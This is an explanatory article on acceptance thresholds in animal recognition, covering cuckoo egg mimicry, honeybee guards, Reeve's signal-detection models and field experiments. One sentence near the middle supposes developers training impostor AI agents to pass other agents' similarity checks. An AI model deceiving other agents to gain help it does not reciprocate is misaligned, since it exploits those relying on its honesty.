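# Acceptance thresholds and arms races between mimics and the receivers that must detect them

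## What is a recognition system, and which two mistakes can it make?

A recognition system is what an organism uses to tell the individuals it should accept from those it should reject. It includes the traits displayed, the senses and memory that assess them, and the response that follows. Suarez, Scharf and colleagues (2020), in *Signal detection, acceptance thresholds and the evolution of animal recognition systems*, see some kind of recognition in nearly every biological interaction, from choosing mates to avoiding predators. A reed warbler, a small songbird that nests in reedbeds, needs a recognition system to look after its own eggs. While the nest is unattended, a female common cuckoo may remove one egg and lay one of her own in its place. The number of eggs stays the same, and the new one looks much like the rest. The warbler can then throw an egg out, abandon the nest, or go on incubating.

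In this encounter the warbler is the *receiver*, the party that accepts or rejects. Its own eggs are the *genuine partners*, a term for anything the receiver gains by accepting. The cuckoo's egg is a *mimic*, which gains from being mistaken for another kind, at the receiver's expense. Shell colour and spotting are the *cues*, the perceivable traits on which the bird can base its decision. It compares them with a *template*, a learned or inherited standard of what its eggs look like. No egg fits the template exactly, so the bird also needs an *acceptance threshold*, a limit on how much mismatch it will accept. A receiver with a permissive threshold has high *tolerance*.

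A bird could in principle do without a template and throw out whichever egg looks different from the rest of the clutch. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) concludes that some hosts do make such comparisons, but that most rely on a template, and a few species may combine the two. The village weaver, an African songbird, is a clear case of template use. Its females reject foreign eggs just as readily when none of their own eggs remain in the nest for comparison, according to earlier experiments cited in *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism* (Lahti, 2006).

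The cuckoo is a *brood parasite*, an animal that leaves its eggs for another species, the host, to raise. About 1% of bird species reproduce only this way. How much the host loses depends on the parasite's chick. A newly hatched common cuckoo evicts everything else from the nest, so the warblers spend the rest of that breeding attempt feeding it and raise no young of their own. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, therefore sets the success of a pair that accepts a cuckoo egg at zero. The exception is a cuckoo egg that fails to hatch, which happened once in 653 British nest records.

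Accepting the cuckoo's egg is an *acceptance error*. If the warbler throws out one of its own eggs instead, it makes a *rejection error*. A bird with four eggs then loses a quarter of its clutch, which is much less than it would lose to a cuckoo. The loss is still serious because most of these warblers have only one or two summers in which to breed, as Nick Davies, who has studied them at Wicken Fen in eastern England since the 1980s, told the University of Cambridge. A bird that deserts the nest over a false alarm loses the whole clutch.

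### Other receivers with the same problem

Cowbirds, the best-known brood parasites of the Americas, lay in the nests of yellow warblers, mockingbirds and other birds. In Africa, the cuckoo finch parasitises several small warblers, including the tawny-flanked prinia and the zitting cisticola, and separate maternal lines of the finch specialise on different hosts. Not all brood parasites mimic their hosts' eggs. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* contrasts the black cuckoo, whose eggs resemble those of the shrikes it exploits, with other cuckoos whose eggs look nothing like the host's and yet stay in the nest.

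Social insects post guards. A honeybee guard at the hive entrance inspects each arrival, relying heavily on smell, and either lets it in or attacks it. Nestmates are the genuine partners, while bees from other hives may have come to steal honey. Most of these robbers don't imitate the colony's odour, and get in only when they happen to smell enough like it. Some insect parasites do imitate their hosts. *The action component of recognition systems* (Liebert and Starks, 2004) describes how the queen of one parasitic paper wasp, *Polistes atrimandibularis*, copies the odour of the species whose colony she takes over.

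Predators judge prey in a similar way. In *Batesian mimicry*, a harmless species escapes attack because it resembles a dangerous one, as the scarlet kingsnake resembles the venomous coral snake. For the predator, "accepting" a snake means taking it for the dangerous kind and leaving it alone. A predator that makes an acceptance error misses a meal, while one that makes a rejection error attacks a real coral snake. Rejection errors are therefore more harmful to the predator than acceptance errors, the reverse of the warbler's situation.

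Some AI agents also measure how similar other agents' way of choosing actions is to their own, and help only those that are similar enough. They can make the same two errors, either helping an impostor that appears similar but gives nothing back or refusing to help an agent that would have cooperated.

### Two curves and a cut-off

Looking more closely can sometimes help a receiver avoid both mistakes, but only up to a point, because its own eggs and the parasite's eggs both vary, and the two ranges overlap.

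A horizontal axis can show how much an egg differs from the template. The warbler's own eggs form a bell curve towards the left, since most of them differ only a little, and cuckoo eggs form a second bell curve further right. The acceptance threshold is a vertical line, and the bird keeps eggs to the left of it and rejects eggs to the right. The part of the cuckoo curve left of the line gives the rate of acceptance errors, and the part of the warbler curve right of it gives the rate of rejection errors. Moving the line left makes the bird catch more cuckoo eggs but also destroy more of its own, and moving it right does the reverse. If the curves overlap, no position of the line eliminates both errors.

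This account comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people pick out a faint tone from background noise. In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve built on it to work out where an animal should set its acceptance threshold, which depends on how common the mimics are and how much harm each mistake does.

The distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations, is the *separation*, d. Skilled mimicry makes it small. If both curves are normal and equally wide, d fixes which pairs of error rates are open to the receiver:

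| Separation d | Rate of each error with the line midway between the peaks | Share of mimics accepted if the receiver rejects 5% of genuine partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 31% | 74% |
| 2 | 16% | 36% |
| 3 | 7% | 9% |

The right-hand column shows that a cautious host rejects fewer mimics when they closely resemble its own eggs. A warbler that rejects at most one in twenty of its own eggs will reject about nine in ten mimics when d is 3, but only about a quarter when d is 1.

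Several things besides the parasite's skill can shrink d. Variation within the host's own clutch does so by widening the left-hand curve. Reed warblers with more uniform clutches eject poorly matching eggs more often, though Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe the wider evidence as mixed. A receiver that checks fewer traits also has a smaller d. Lehmann and Perrin (2002), in *Altruism, Dispersal, and Phenotype-Matching Kin Recognition*, modelled animals that judge relatedness from a handful of traits, where the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of traits. With an average similarity of 0.3 among group members and zero among strangers, their formula puts the two groups about one standard deviation apart when the animal checks ten traits, but only about half of one when it checks three. Noise in the nervous system can also reduce d. A value of d calculated from behaviour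 therefore depends on both how different the eggs are and how well the bird sees the difference.

Real receivers depart from these idealised curves. Some thrushes reject eggs that are browner than their own but tolerate eggs that differ as much in the blue-green direction, so a single axis of "dissimilarity" does not predict their behaviour. The few tests so far give more support to the assumption that the curves are normal and equally wide. Sumner and Sumner (2020), in *Signal detection*, tested it on carpenter ants, using the number of aggressive acts towards an incomer as a measure of the guard's confidence, and found error rates close to the predicted pattern.

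In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied four hosts of the cuckoo finch in Zambia. In each nest, they swapped one egg for an egg from another female of the same species. One of the hosts, the zitting cisticola, has six distinct types of egg, which differ in whether the shell is blue or white and whether the markings are large or small, pale or dark. Each female lays only one type. The cisticolas rejected 51 of the 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched. They therefore made 36 acceptance errors in 90 trials (40%), compared with roughly half in the other three species, and threw out an egg of their own only once.

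The zitting cisticola made fewer errors of both kinds than the other hosts, which a shift of the threshold alone cannot achieve. This is probably because a female's own eggs always fall in her own category, while a random foreign egg matches it only about one time in six. The field trials happened to include too many matching eggs. When Dixit and colleagues corrected for this, their estimate of acceptance errors fell to 15%, compared with more than 35% in each of the other hosts. A comparison of four species cannot prove that the categories are the cause, and a parasite egg of the right type is still accepted.

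The same experiment also shows that the two curves are specific to one receiver and its template. Even if parasite eggs and host eggs have exactly the same range of colours across a whole population, an individual female can still pick out most of the foreign ones, because she compares them with her own eggs and not with the species average.

### What has changed when behaviour changes?

One population of hosts may throw out fewer foreign eggs than another because its threshold has become more permissive, or because the template or the cues have changed.

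Village weavers show how misleading the raw rejection rate can be. People took the species from West Africa to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola more than two centuries ago, and no parasite there mimics its eggs. Lahti placed eggs from other weavers in nests in both places. When one egg was spotted and the other plain, weavers in The Gambia rejected 55% of the foreign eggs and weavers on Hispaniola 15%. But on Hispaniola, eggs within a clutch had become more variable, and the eggs of different females more alike. When Lahti used some painted eggs to restore the missing range of colours and compared birds that faced the same degree of mismatch, the difference between the populations was no longer detectable. The birds' ability to recognise foreign eggs had apparently survived a hundred generations without a cuckoo, although the cues it relied on had decayed.

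A template can change too, as when a bird learns what its own eggs look like. Young great reed warblers accept parasitic eggs more often than experienced females do, and an incomplete template would explain this even if both groups were equally tolerant. Liebert and Starks warn that researchers can mistake an updated template for a flexible threshold, because in both cases the same animal responds differently to the same cue.

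In other cases the receiver recognises the mimic and lets it stay. At Llangorse Lake in Wales, where cuckoos had parasitised none of 329 reed warbler nests, Lindholm watched birds peck at a hard resin egg up to 100 times in half an hour. Birds that did this were no more likely to get rid of the egg than to keep it. When Lindholm instead painted one of the warblers' own eggs brown, which they could break, they rejected it significantly more often than the resin egg, so many of the birds that had accepted the resin egg had noticed it.

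Measuring both errors together can separate a change in the threshold from a change in d. Under the equal-width assumption, d is z(share of genuine partners accepted) minus z(share of mimics accepted), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Sumner and Sumner applied this to an experiment by Margaret Couvillon and colleagues on honeybee guards. At the hive entrance, the guards accepted 81% of nestmates and 13% of strangers, which puts d at roughly two. In plastic arenas away from the hive, they let in more strangers. The calculation pointed to both poorer discrimination (a lower d) and greater tolerance (a more permissive threshold). The method cannot show whether d fell because the odour cues were weaker or because the guards processed them less well.

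Mixed cases like this are common. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, reviewed 45 papers that drew predictions directly from Reeve's models. Both the threshold and the cues had shifted in about 43% of them, and only the threshold had shifted in about 41%.

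## Where should the acceptance threshold be set?

Reeve's theory sets the threshold at the level that gives the receiver the largest average net gain. In the simplest of his 1989 models, a guard meets individuals one after another and accepts or rejects each. A share *m* of them are mimics. The guard gains *B* by accepting a genuine partner and loses *C* by accepting a mimic.

Both quantities compare accepting with rejecting. Ord, King and Young (2011), in *Contrasting Theory with the Empirical Data of Species Recognition*, applied Reeve's equations to animals that have to tell their own species from others, and split each quantity into two parts. *B* is the benefit of accepting a genuine partner plus any harm from rejecting it. *C* is the harm that an accepted mimic does minus any harm that rejecting it would have caused, such as from a fight at the entrance.

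### Deriving the rule

Suppose the guard accepts every individual whose cue falls below a threshold *t*. Let G(t) be the share of genuine partners below *t*, and M(t) the share of mimics below it. Compared with turning everyone away, the guard's average gain per encounter is

(1 − m)B · G(t) − mC · M(t)

Now loosen the threshold very slightly. The guard lets in a few more genuine partners, in proportion to g(t), the height of their curve at that point. It also lets in a few more mimics, in proportion to h(t), the height of the mimics' curve. Loosening pays as long as

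(1 − m)B · g(t) > mC · h(t)

The guard should accept an individual with cue *x* if (1 − m)B · g(x) is greater than mC · h(x). The best threshold is the value of *x* at which these two quantities are equal.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an individual with cue *x* is a mimic is m·h(x) / [m·h(x) + (1 − m)·g(x)]. The inequality holds exactly when this chance is below B/(B + C), whatever the shapes of the two curves. If a mimic does three times as much harm as a genuine partner does good (for example, B = 1 and C = 3), the guard should accept anyone who is less than 25% likely to be a mimic.

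A formula for *t* itself does require a shape. For two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for genuine partners and on *d* for mimics, the ratio g(x)/h(x) equals e^(d²/2 − dx). The guard should accept as long as this ratio exceeds mC/[(1 − m)B]. Taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives

t = d/2 + (1/d) · ln[(1 − m)B / (mC)]

The first term, d/2, is the point midway between the peaks. The second term moves the threshold towards tolerance if (1 − m)B is larger than mC, and towards strictness if it is smaller. If B and C are equal, the best threshold is at the midpoint only when mimics and genuine partners are equally common.

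Doubling the harm that each mimic does has the same effect as doubling the odds of meeting one, because both change the ratio inside the logarithm by the same factor. Either change tightens the threshold by (ln 2)/d, which is about 0.35 standard deviations when d is 2 and about 1.4 when d is 0.5. More skilled mimics have a smaller d, so the best threshold shifts more when their numbers change.

### How the number and skill of mimics move the threshold

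The table applies the formula with B = 1 and C = 3. The average genuine partner is at zero on the scale for *t*, so a guard with a negative threshold turns away more than half of its genuine partners.

| Share of mimics, m | Separation, d | Best threshold, t | Genuine partners accepted | Mimics accepted | Average gain per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.55 | 94% | 33% | 0.75 |
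| 0.1 | 1 | 1.60 | 95% | 73% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.45 | 99% | 97% | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.65 | 74% | 9% | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 1 | −0.19 | 42% | 12% | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.14 | 13% | 5% | 0.02 |

For this guard, more mimics always mean a stricter threshold. Raising *m* lowers (1 − m)/m and changes nothing else in the formula, so *t* falls at every value of *d*.

More skilled mimics can make the best threshold stricter or more lenient, depending on how common mimics are. A guard facing near-perfect mimicry should accept almost everyone if one individual in ten is a mimic, but almost no one if four in ten are. The switch occurs at the break-even frequency B/(B + C), here 0.25, where accepting everyone and rejecting everyone are equally good for the guard on average. If the cues carry little information, an individual's chance of being a mimic stays close to *m*, the overall frequency of mimics,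 however it looks, so the guard can do little better than compare *m* with the break-even frequency and treat everyone alike.

Below the break-even frequency, the best threshold first tightens and then loosens as mimics improve. With *m* at 0.1, it tightens from 1.87 when d is 3 to 1.48 when d is about 1.5, then begins to loosen. While the mimics are still fairly easy to tell apart, the guard does best to tighten its threshold as their curve moves inwards. Once they are harder to tell apart, tightening further would make it reject too many genuine partners. Above the break-even frequency, every improvement in the mimics makes the best threshold stricter.

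The right-hand column of the table gives some idea of how much a recognition system adds. With *m* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.5, a guard with the best possible threshold gains 0.601 per encounter, and a guard that admits everyone without inspection gains 0.600. That difference would disappear if inspection reduced the guard's gain even slightly. A receiver that never rejects anyone may therefore be behaving optimally, and Liebert and Starks caution against interpreting a lack of discrimination as an inability to recognise. They suggest that many parents feed any young they find in their nest because strangers rarely appear there, which would explain why researchers can so easily swap young between nests.

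The moorhen, a water bird, is an example of the opposite policy. A female that has not yet started to lay destroys any egg that appears in her nest. None of the eggs can be hers, so *m* is 1 and no cue could justify accepting one. Once she has laid, rejecting an egg risks destroying her own offspring, and she becomes more tolerant.

### When rejecting means trying again

A guard can accept any number of individuals, and rejecting one does not affect its next decision. An animal looking for a mate or a nest site, however, may accept only one candidate and must keep searching if it rejects the current one. Reeve called this case "search-and-settle".

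Let a genuine mate be worth *F* and a mimic *f*, which is negative if the mimic does harm, and let each inspection cost *s*. In the notation used above, the equation that Ord and colleagues took from Reeve gives the expected value of the whole search as

W = [(1 − m)F · G(t) + m·f · M(t) − s] / [(1 − m) · G(t) + m · M(t)]

The numerator is the average payoff from one inspection. The denominator is the chance that the inspection ends the search, and dividing by it accounts for all the inspections the animal will need. Setting the derivative to zero gives the guard's rule again, with *F* − *W* in place of *B* and *W* − *f* in place of *C*. A searcher that rejects a candidate can keep searching, which is worth *W*, so a candidate must be worth more than *W* to be accepted.

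*W* accounts for the fitness lost while waiting for a better candidate. If searching reduces fitness more, *W* falls, so a genuine mate is worth more by comparison and a mistake does less harm. The searcher should then become more tolerant, and if *W* drops as low as *f* it should take the first candidate it meets. Ord and colleagues assumed that a female loses 5 units of fitness by responding to a male of the wrong species, that a male loses nothing by the same mistake, and that either sex loses 1 unit with each inspection. In their calculations, females were generally choosier, and males courted any female once searching reduced fitness enough. Honeybee swarms similarly settle for an inferior nest cavity when rain or low energy stores hurry them.

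More mimics no longer guarantee a stricter threshold. Suppose a genuine mate adds 1 to a searcher's payoff, a mimic adds nothing, each inspection subtracts 0.1, and *d* is 2. As the share of mimics rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the best threshold tightens from 1.22 to 0.73. It is almost the same, 0.71, at a share of 0.7, but loosens to 0.90 at 0.8. At 0.9, the searcher should accept the first candidate it meets. *W* has by then fallen from 0.85 to zero, because mimics are so common that the inspections needed to find a genuine mate subtract as much as the mate adds.

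A similar reversal can occur without a search for a single partner. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that must build up energy reserves before it can breed. At each step it receives an ambiguous sign of danger and either feeds or flees. Feeding adds one unit to its reserves and fleeing uses one up, but feeding while a predator is present is fatal. Feeding amounts to accepting the situation as safe, and the chance *p* that a predator is present corresponds to *m*.

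A simpler version of the model, by McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, removes the risk of starvation and reduces the problem to one equation. Let θ be the probability that the animal ever gets its reserves one unit higher. It may feed safely and gain the unit at once, with probability *b*. Or it may flee, with probability *a*, and then it has two units to make up. Hence

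θ = b + aθ²

The best threshold is the one that makes θ largest. With *d* at 2 and no other cause of death, solving the equation gives thresholds of about 0.54, 0.61 and 0.76 when predators are present 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, so the animal should take more risks as its surroundings become more dangerous. In the guard's rule, *B* is now 1 − θ² and *C* is θ². More predators lower θ, which raises *B* and lowers *C*, and in this model these changes outweigh the greater chance that a predator is present now.

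The reversal depends on fleeing using up reserves that the animal must later replace under the same danger. If fleeing uses no reserves, the ordinary prediction holds. If disease or accidents may kill the animal while it waits, the best threshold first tightens and then loosens as predators become more common. If the danger is likely to pass soon, the animal does better to hold back until it has passed.

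Some receivers of mimicry resemble the guard, and others resemble the foraging animal. A reed warbler that ejects an egg does not meet more cuckoos by doing so, so the guard's rule should fit it fairly well. The rule fits less well if the warbler deserts, because cuckoos may also lay in its next nest. Male *Photinus* fireflies are closer still to the foraging animal. They fly down to females that answer their flashes, but some answers come from predatory *Photuris* females that imitate the signal and eat the males. A male that ignores a doubtful answer still needs a mate, and the next answer may be just as dangerous. As McNamara and Trimmer point out, Reeve noticed in 1989 that a change in frequency could move the threshold in either direction, though few later authors took this up.

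Reeve also modelled repeated search, as when a male looks for one female after another. Here, accepting a candidate takes time but doesn't end the search. If the male maximises his gain per hour, he should accept a candidate only if it is worth more than he would expect to gain elsewhere in the time that mating takes. That expected gain replaces *W* in the rule. A mimic that does no direct harm still wastes the time he spends on it.

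### When payoffs depend on other receivers, or do not add up

In Reeve's frequency-dependent guard model, unlike the cases discussed so far, one receiver's best threshold depends on the thresholds of others, because relatives meet in pairs and each affects how the other fares. An individual's payoff depends on both its own tolerance and that of the rest of the population, and *B* and *C* are no longer fixed numbers. The solution is an *evolutionarily stable* threshold, which no rare alternative can beat once everyone else has adopted it.

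Relatedness also affects where the threshold should be set, since an animal that helps its kin passes on some of its own genes through them. Lehmann and Perrin summarize Reeve's results as showing that individuals should be more tolerant when they are more closely related to the partners they want, when they meet those partners more often, or when helping brings larger benefits.

In the robber–competitor model, which is also frequency-dependent, a guard protects a resource. A honeybee that steals from another hive strengthens its own colony and weakens the one it robs. If the two colonies compete, *C* must include the robber's gain as well as the honey lost. The advantage an admitted robber brings its colony can depend on how easily it gets into other hives.

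Reeve's remaining model deals with costs and benefits that do not simply add up. Scharf and colleagues give usurpers and cannibals as examples. Suppose ten usurpers try to enter a nest during a season, and one is enough to destroy the colony. A guard that accepts 10% of them leaves the colony a 35% chance of surviving, while a guard that accepts 5% leaves it a 60% chance. Multiplying *C* by the expected number of usurpers admitted would imply that the first guard loses the whole colony on average, which overstates the danger because a colony can die only once. In the rule, *C* has to reflect everything the colony still stands to gain, including contributions from genuine partners already inside. The more a colony has to lose, the stricter its guards should be.

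Researchers have used the six models very unevenly. Scharf and colleagues could match 294 papers each to one of them. Two-thirds of these papers fitted the simple guard model, a fifth fitted the frequency-dependent guard model with pairs of kin, and less than a tenth fitted each of the other four. None of the 45 papers that drew predictions directly from Reeve used the repeated-search model. The prediction that more mimics lead to stricter thresholds is therefore familiar in large part because of work on guards, especially those of social insects.

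### What the rule takes for granted

The formula for *t* applies only to normal curves of equal width. Sumner and Sumner note that Reeve's theory doesn't have this restriction, and the inequality behind the formula works with any pair of curves. Ord and colleagues, for instance, used a slightly wider curve for other species than for the animal's own species, because the strangers an animal meets will often belong to more than one species. However, a single cut-off is the best policy only if the chance that an individual is a mimic rises steadily with dissimilarity.

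The theory also assumes that every individual falls on a single axis. A receiver with several cues can in principle satisfy this assumption by combining them into one number, the ratio of g to h for the whole set. The thrushes that reject brown eggs more readily than blue-green ones would violate the assumption if the axis were overall colour difference, but their behaviour might be consistent with it if the axis measured how likely each colour is to belong to a parasite.

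A more serious simplification is to treat the curves as fixed. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, defend this for comparisons over short periods, when the animals' cues have already developed and only the threshold can change. Over many generations the cues may evolve along with the threshold, and in their own model, mimics can invest in being mistaken for genuine partners.

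The curves can move even without mimicry. In Lehmann and Perrin's model, the traits that animals compare are partly inherited. When residents make few errors, more of the benefits of helping go to other residents, who then leave more offspring in the group. The group's members become more closely related and look more alike, which makes immigrants easier to recognise. Frequent dispersal has the opposite effect and increases the overlap between the curves. In this model, *d* and *m* both depend partly on the threshold, whereas Reeve's model treats them as given.

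The mimics in Reeve's basic model also don't react to the threshold. Real robbers might visit a hive more often once its guards relax, so that *m* rises with tolerance. A developer might even train impostor AI agents against the threshold they have to pass. A threshold that was best against earlier mimics can then be a poor choice against those that appear in response to it.

### Learning how common mimics are

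The receiver also has to know *m*, or behave as if it did. Natural selection can produce a suitable threshold if the share of mimics stays about the same for many generations. If the share varies between places or years, an inherited threshold will often be wrong. Scharf and colleagues suggest that receivers may instead update their thresholds in a Bayesian way, so that a run of bad encounters raises the share of mimics they expect and makes them stricter.

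In a simple version, the receiver estimates *m* by counting. Suppose its initial expectation is equivalent to having met one mimic in ten individuals, and it then meets four mimics among the next ten. Its estimate of *m* rises to (1 + 4)/(10 + 10), or 0.25. With B = 1, C = 3 and *d* = 1, its best threshold falls from 1.60 to 0.50. If its initial expectation were instead equivalent to ten mimics in a hundred, the same ten encounters would raise its estimate only to 14/110, about 0.13, and tighten its threshold only to 1.33.

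This count assumes that the receiver finds out which individuals were mimics. Often it observes only the cue, and then each encounter should add to the count of mimics roughly the probability that the individual was one. If *m* starts at 0.1 and *d* is 1, an individual two standard deviations from the average genuine partner has a 33% chance of being a mimic. If *d* is 0.5, the chance is only 21%. Skilled mimics therefore slow the receiver's learning about how common mimics are, just when the best threshold is most sensitive to that frequency.

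Rejection can also prevent a receiver from learning, if it discovers its mistakes only after accepting an individual. After an unlucky start, such a receiver may reject everyone and never find out that the mimics have left. Another source of evidence, such as seeing a cuckoo near the nest, would avoid this problem.

Updating a threshold is not always worthwhile. Liebert and Starks report a theoretical result by Barney Luttbeg that an animal choosing a mate is likely to do best with a fixed threshold only if searching takes a lot of time or effort, there are many possible mates, and the animal already knows accurately how their quality varies. With little information or few candidates, it may do better to revise its standard or compare several candidates. How far back a receiver's memory should reach depends on how quickly conditions change. If the share of mimics is stable, every past encounter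 is useful evidence, but if it shifts within days, old encounters can mislead and the receiver should give more weight to recent ones.

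## Do animals shift their thresholds as the theory predicts?

Researchers have derived a numerical prediction from the theory for reed warblers and compared it with the birds' behaviour. In 1996 Nick Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik estimated how common cuckoos must be before a warbler gains by rejecting eggs that look much like its own. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* sets out the calculation, which measures each outcome by how many of the warbler's own eggs survive.

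### The reed warbler's break-even point

An average clutch has four eggs, and a cuckoo's visit leaves three of the warblers' own. If the warblers accept the cuckoo's egg, they raise none of them. If they try to reject it, they pick the wrong egg 30% of the time and again raise none, because the cuckoo stays. The other 70% of the time, they get rid of the cuckoo's egg but crack an average of 0.5 of their own, which leaves 2.5. Trying to reject the egg therefore saves an average of 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 eggs.

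In a nest without a cuckoo, a pair that accepts everything keeps all four eggs. Davies and colleagues assumed that a pair inclined to reject would make a mistake 30% of the time. Each mistake destroys 1.2 eggs on average, so the pair keeps an average of (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8) = 3.64 eggs.

| | Accept every egg | Try to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Nest with a cuckoo egg | 0 | 1.75 |
| Nest without one | 4 | 3.64 |

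Trying to reject therefore gains 1.75 eggs in a parasitised nest and loses 0.36 in an unparasitised one. It is better on average than accepting if more than 0.36/(0.36 + 1.75), or about 17%, of nests are parasitised. This is the break-even frequency B/(B + C) from the guard's rule, applied to a whole clutch. Davies rounds 3.64 to 3.6 first and gets 19%, and the 1996 paper gave a range of 19–41%.

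The least certain input is the error rate in nests without a cuckoo, which the researchers assumed. If it were 15% instead of 30%, the break-even point would drop to about 9%. Lindholm instead calculated how low this rate would have to be for rejection to be beneficial. With somewhat different figures for the other inputs, the rate at 1% parasitism had to be at most about one mistake in 190 clutches. Where cuckoos are that rare, even a very accurate warbler may do better to accept every egg.

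Cuckoos parasitised 22% of reed warbler nests on the Cambridgeshire fens in 1985 and 9% in 1986, and 6% across Britain as a whole. These rates are mostly below the break-even point and, as predicted, the warblers accepted most foreign eggs, including 81% of real cuckoo eggs and 97% of the mimetic model eggs that Davies and Brooke gave them. The agreement is only rough, however. The calculation compares two fixed policies, whereas a real warbler can also consider how odd a particular egg looks. Rejecting an egg that looks nothing like the warbler's own carries less risk of a mistake, so it should be worthwhile at much lower rates of parasitism.

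### Where cuckoos are common and where they are rare

At Wicken Fen, cuckoos parasitised 22% of warbler nests in 1985 but only 2–6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of warblers that rejected non-mimetic model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies argues that rejection fell too fast for genetic change to explain it, so individual birds were probably adjusting to the risk of parasitism. The University of Cambridge (2016) later reported that the parasitism rate was 2% and that the warblers were still much less likely to eject an egg than in the 1980s.

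Comparisons between places and within seasons support the same conclusion as the trend at one site, which alone could have other causes. Lindholm put the same kind of model egg in nests at four British sites, where the rate of parasitism ranged from zero to 9%, and found that the warblers were more tolerant where cuckoos were rarer. Young reed warblers settle nearly 50 km from their birthplace on average, so the populations mix enough to make large genetic differences unlikely. At Wicken Fen, both parasitism and rejection also decline as the season goes on. Rejection did not decline at the two sites without parasitism that Lindholm checked, which makes it less likely that the birds simply become more tolerant as they run out of time to nest again.

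Moving birds between sites is a more direct test. Lindholm caught 35 warblers at Wicken Fen and released them at Llangorse Lake, where the reedbed had no cuckoos. Only two were found nesting, each with a local mate, and both pairs accepted a model egg. This is what we would expect if thresholds are flexible, but two nests are too few to be conclusive.

### What the sight of a cuckoo changes

Seeing a cuckoo at the nest should make a warbler stricter about which eggs it accepts, because the cuckoo's presence raises the chance that one of them is foreign. When Davies and Brooke placed a stuffed cuckoo on reed warbler nests in the 1980s, rejection rose to 56%. Cuckoos sometimes visit nests just to inspect them, so we wouldn't expect warblers to reject an egg every time they see one.

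Lindholm repeated the experiment at Llangorse Lake and at Pannel Valley, where parasitism was very rare, and found no effect. She then kept a stuffed cuckoo in the reeds at Llangorse Lake for several hours a day, with recorded calls, and showed each pair another stuffed cuckoo at the nest. The warblers still didn't reject more eggs.

Bayes' rule offers one explanation. With the payoffs above, a warbler should start rejecting once the odds that its nest contains a cuckoo egg exceed 0.36 to 1.75. If 15% of nests are parasitised, seeing a cuckoo justifies rejection if it is only 1.2 times as likely at a parasitised nest as at an unparasitised one, but if 2% are parasitised, it has to be ten times as likely. The same stuffed bird could therefore be enough to prompt rejection at Wicken Fen in 1985 but far from enough in Wales.

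A later experiment by Rose Thorogood and Davies at Wicken Fen, done after cuckoos had become scarce there, fits this explanation. They placed model cuckoos at a pair's own nest, on a neighbour's territory with broadcasts of warbler alarm calls, or in both places. According to the University of Cambridge, the birds rejected more eggs only when the models were in both places.

Seeing a real cuckoo has so far had less effect on egg rejection than seeing a stuffed one. Štětková, Šulc and colleagues, in *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue*, filmed great reed warblers in the Czech Republic and analysed 70 parasitised nests. The warblers rejected the cuckoo's egg in 20 of the 49 nests (41%) where they saw it being laid and in 6 of the 21 (29%) where they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from the sight of the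 cuckoo more than halving the odds of rejection to it raising them about fivefold. A mismatch in background colour between the cuckoo's egg and the host's clearly increased rejection. Štětková and colleagues point out that earlier experimenters often left a stuffed cuckoo at the nest for five minutes, while a real one usually stays for seconds, and that nobody had checked whether the birds had already met a live cuckoo.

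Cuckoos parasitised about three-quarters of the nests at the Czech site, so a warbler would have learned little from one more sighting, which may explain the weak effect. But the risk was so far above any plausible break-even point that the birds should have been very strict, and yet they accepted the cuckoo's egg in 44 of the 70 nests.

### After a foreign egg has turned up

A foreign egg in the nest is better evidence of parasitism than a passing cuckoo. Hauber, Moskát and Bán (2006), in *Experimental shift in hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs*, gave great reed warblers one of their own eggs with spots painted on it and the background colour still visible. The birds usually accepted it. But they rejected the same kind of egg if they had already rejected one of their own eggs with its background colour completely painted over. The change took place within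 a single bout of laying, so genetic differences cannot explain it.

In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in the grey bushchat, a small songbird that lays blue eggs and is a common cuckoo host in Yunnan, China. Only 1 of 18 bushchats rejected a blue model egg. When the researchers first added a white egg from another species and waited for the bushchat to throw it out, 6 of 11 then rejected the blue model. The second group included only birds that had already rejected an egg, but this selection can hardly account for the difference, since 14 of 15 birds in a separate group also rejected the white egg.

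A more serious problem is that the second group received the blue egg later in incubation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these birds had had more time to learn what their own eggs looked like. They also suggest that rejecting the white egg made the birds inspect the clutch more carefully. Either effect would improve discrimination, so rejection could rise without any change in the threshold. A group that received its first foreign egg at the later stage would have helped separate these explanations.

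### Guards that adjust to the threat of robbery

Honeybees rob other hives when flowers are scarce. When nectar is plentiful, they have little reason to risk a fight, so there should be fewer robbers, they should do less harm, and guards should be less strict. Stephen Downs and Francis Ratnieks followed colonies in Florida as the citrus trees came into bloom. *Honeybee, Apis mellifera, guards use adaptive acceptance thresholds to limit worker reproductive parasitism* (Chapman, Makinson and colleagues, 2009) reports that these colonies' guards accepted 25% of bees from other hives in poor conditions and all of them in good conditions.

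Alternatively, the bees' odours may have changed. If every colony is feeding on the same blossom, strangers may start to smell like nestmates, and a guard with a fixed threshold would let more of them in. Downs, Ratnieks and colleagues tested this by feeding colonies different diets, with and without a food odour, and moving workers between them. Guards did not use food odours to recognise strangers, so a shift in threshold is the likelier explanation.

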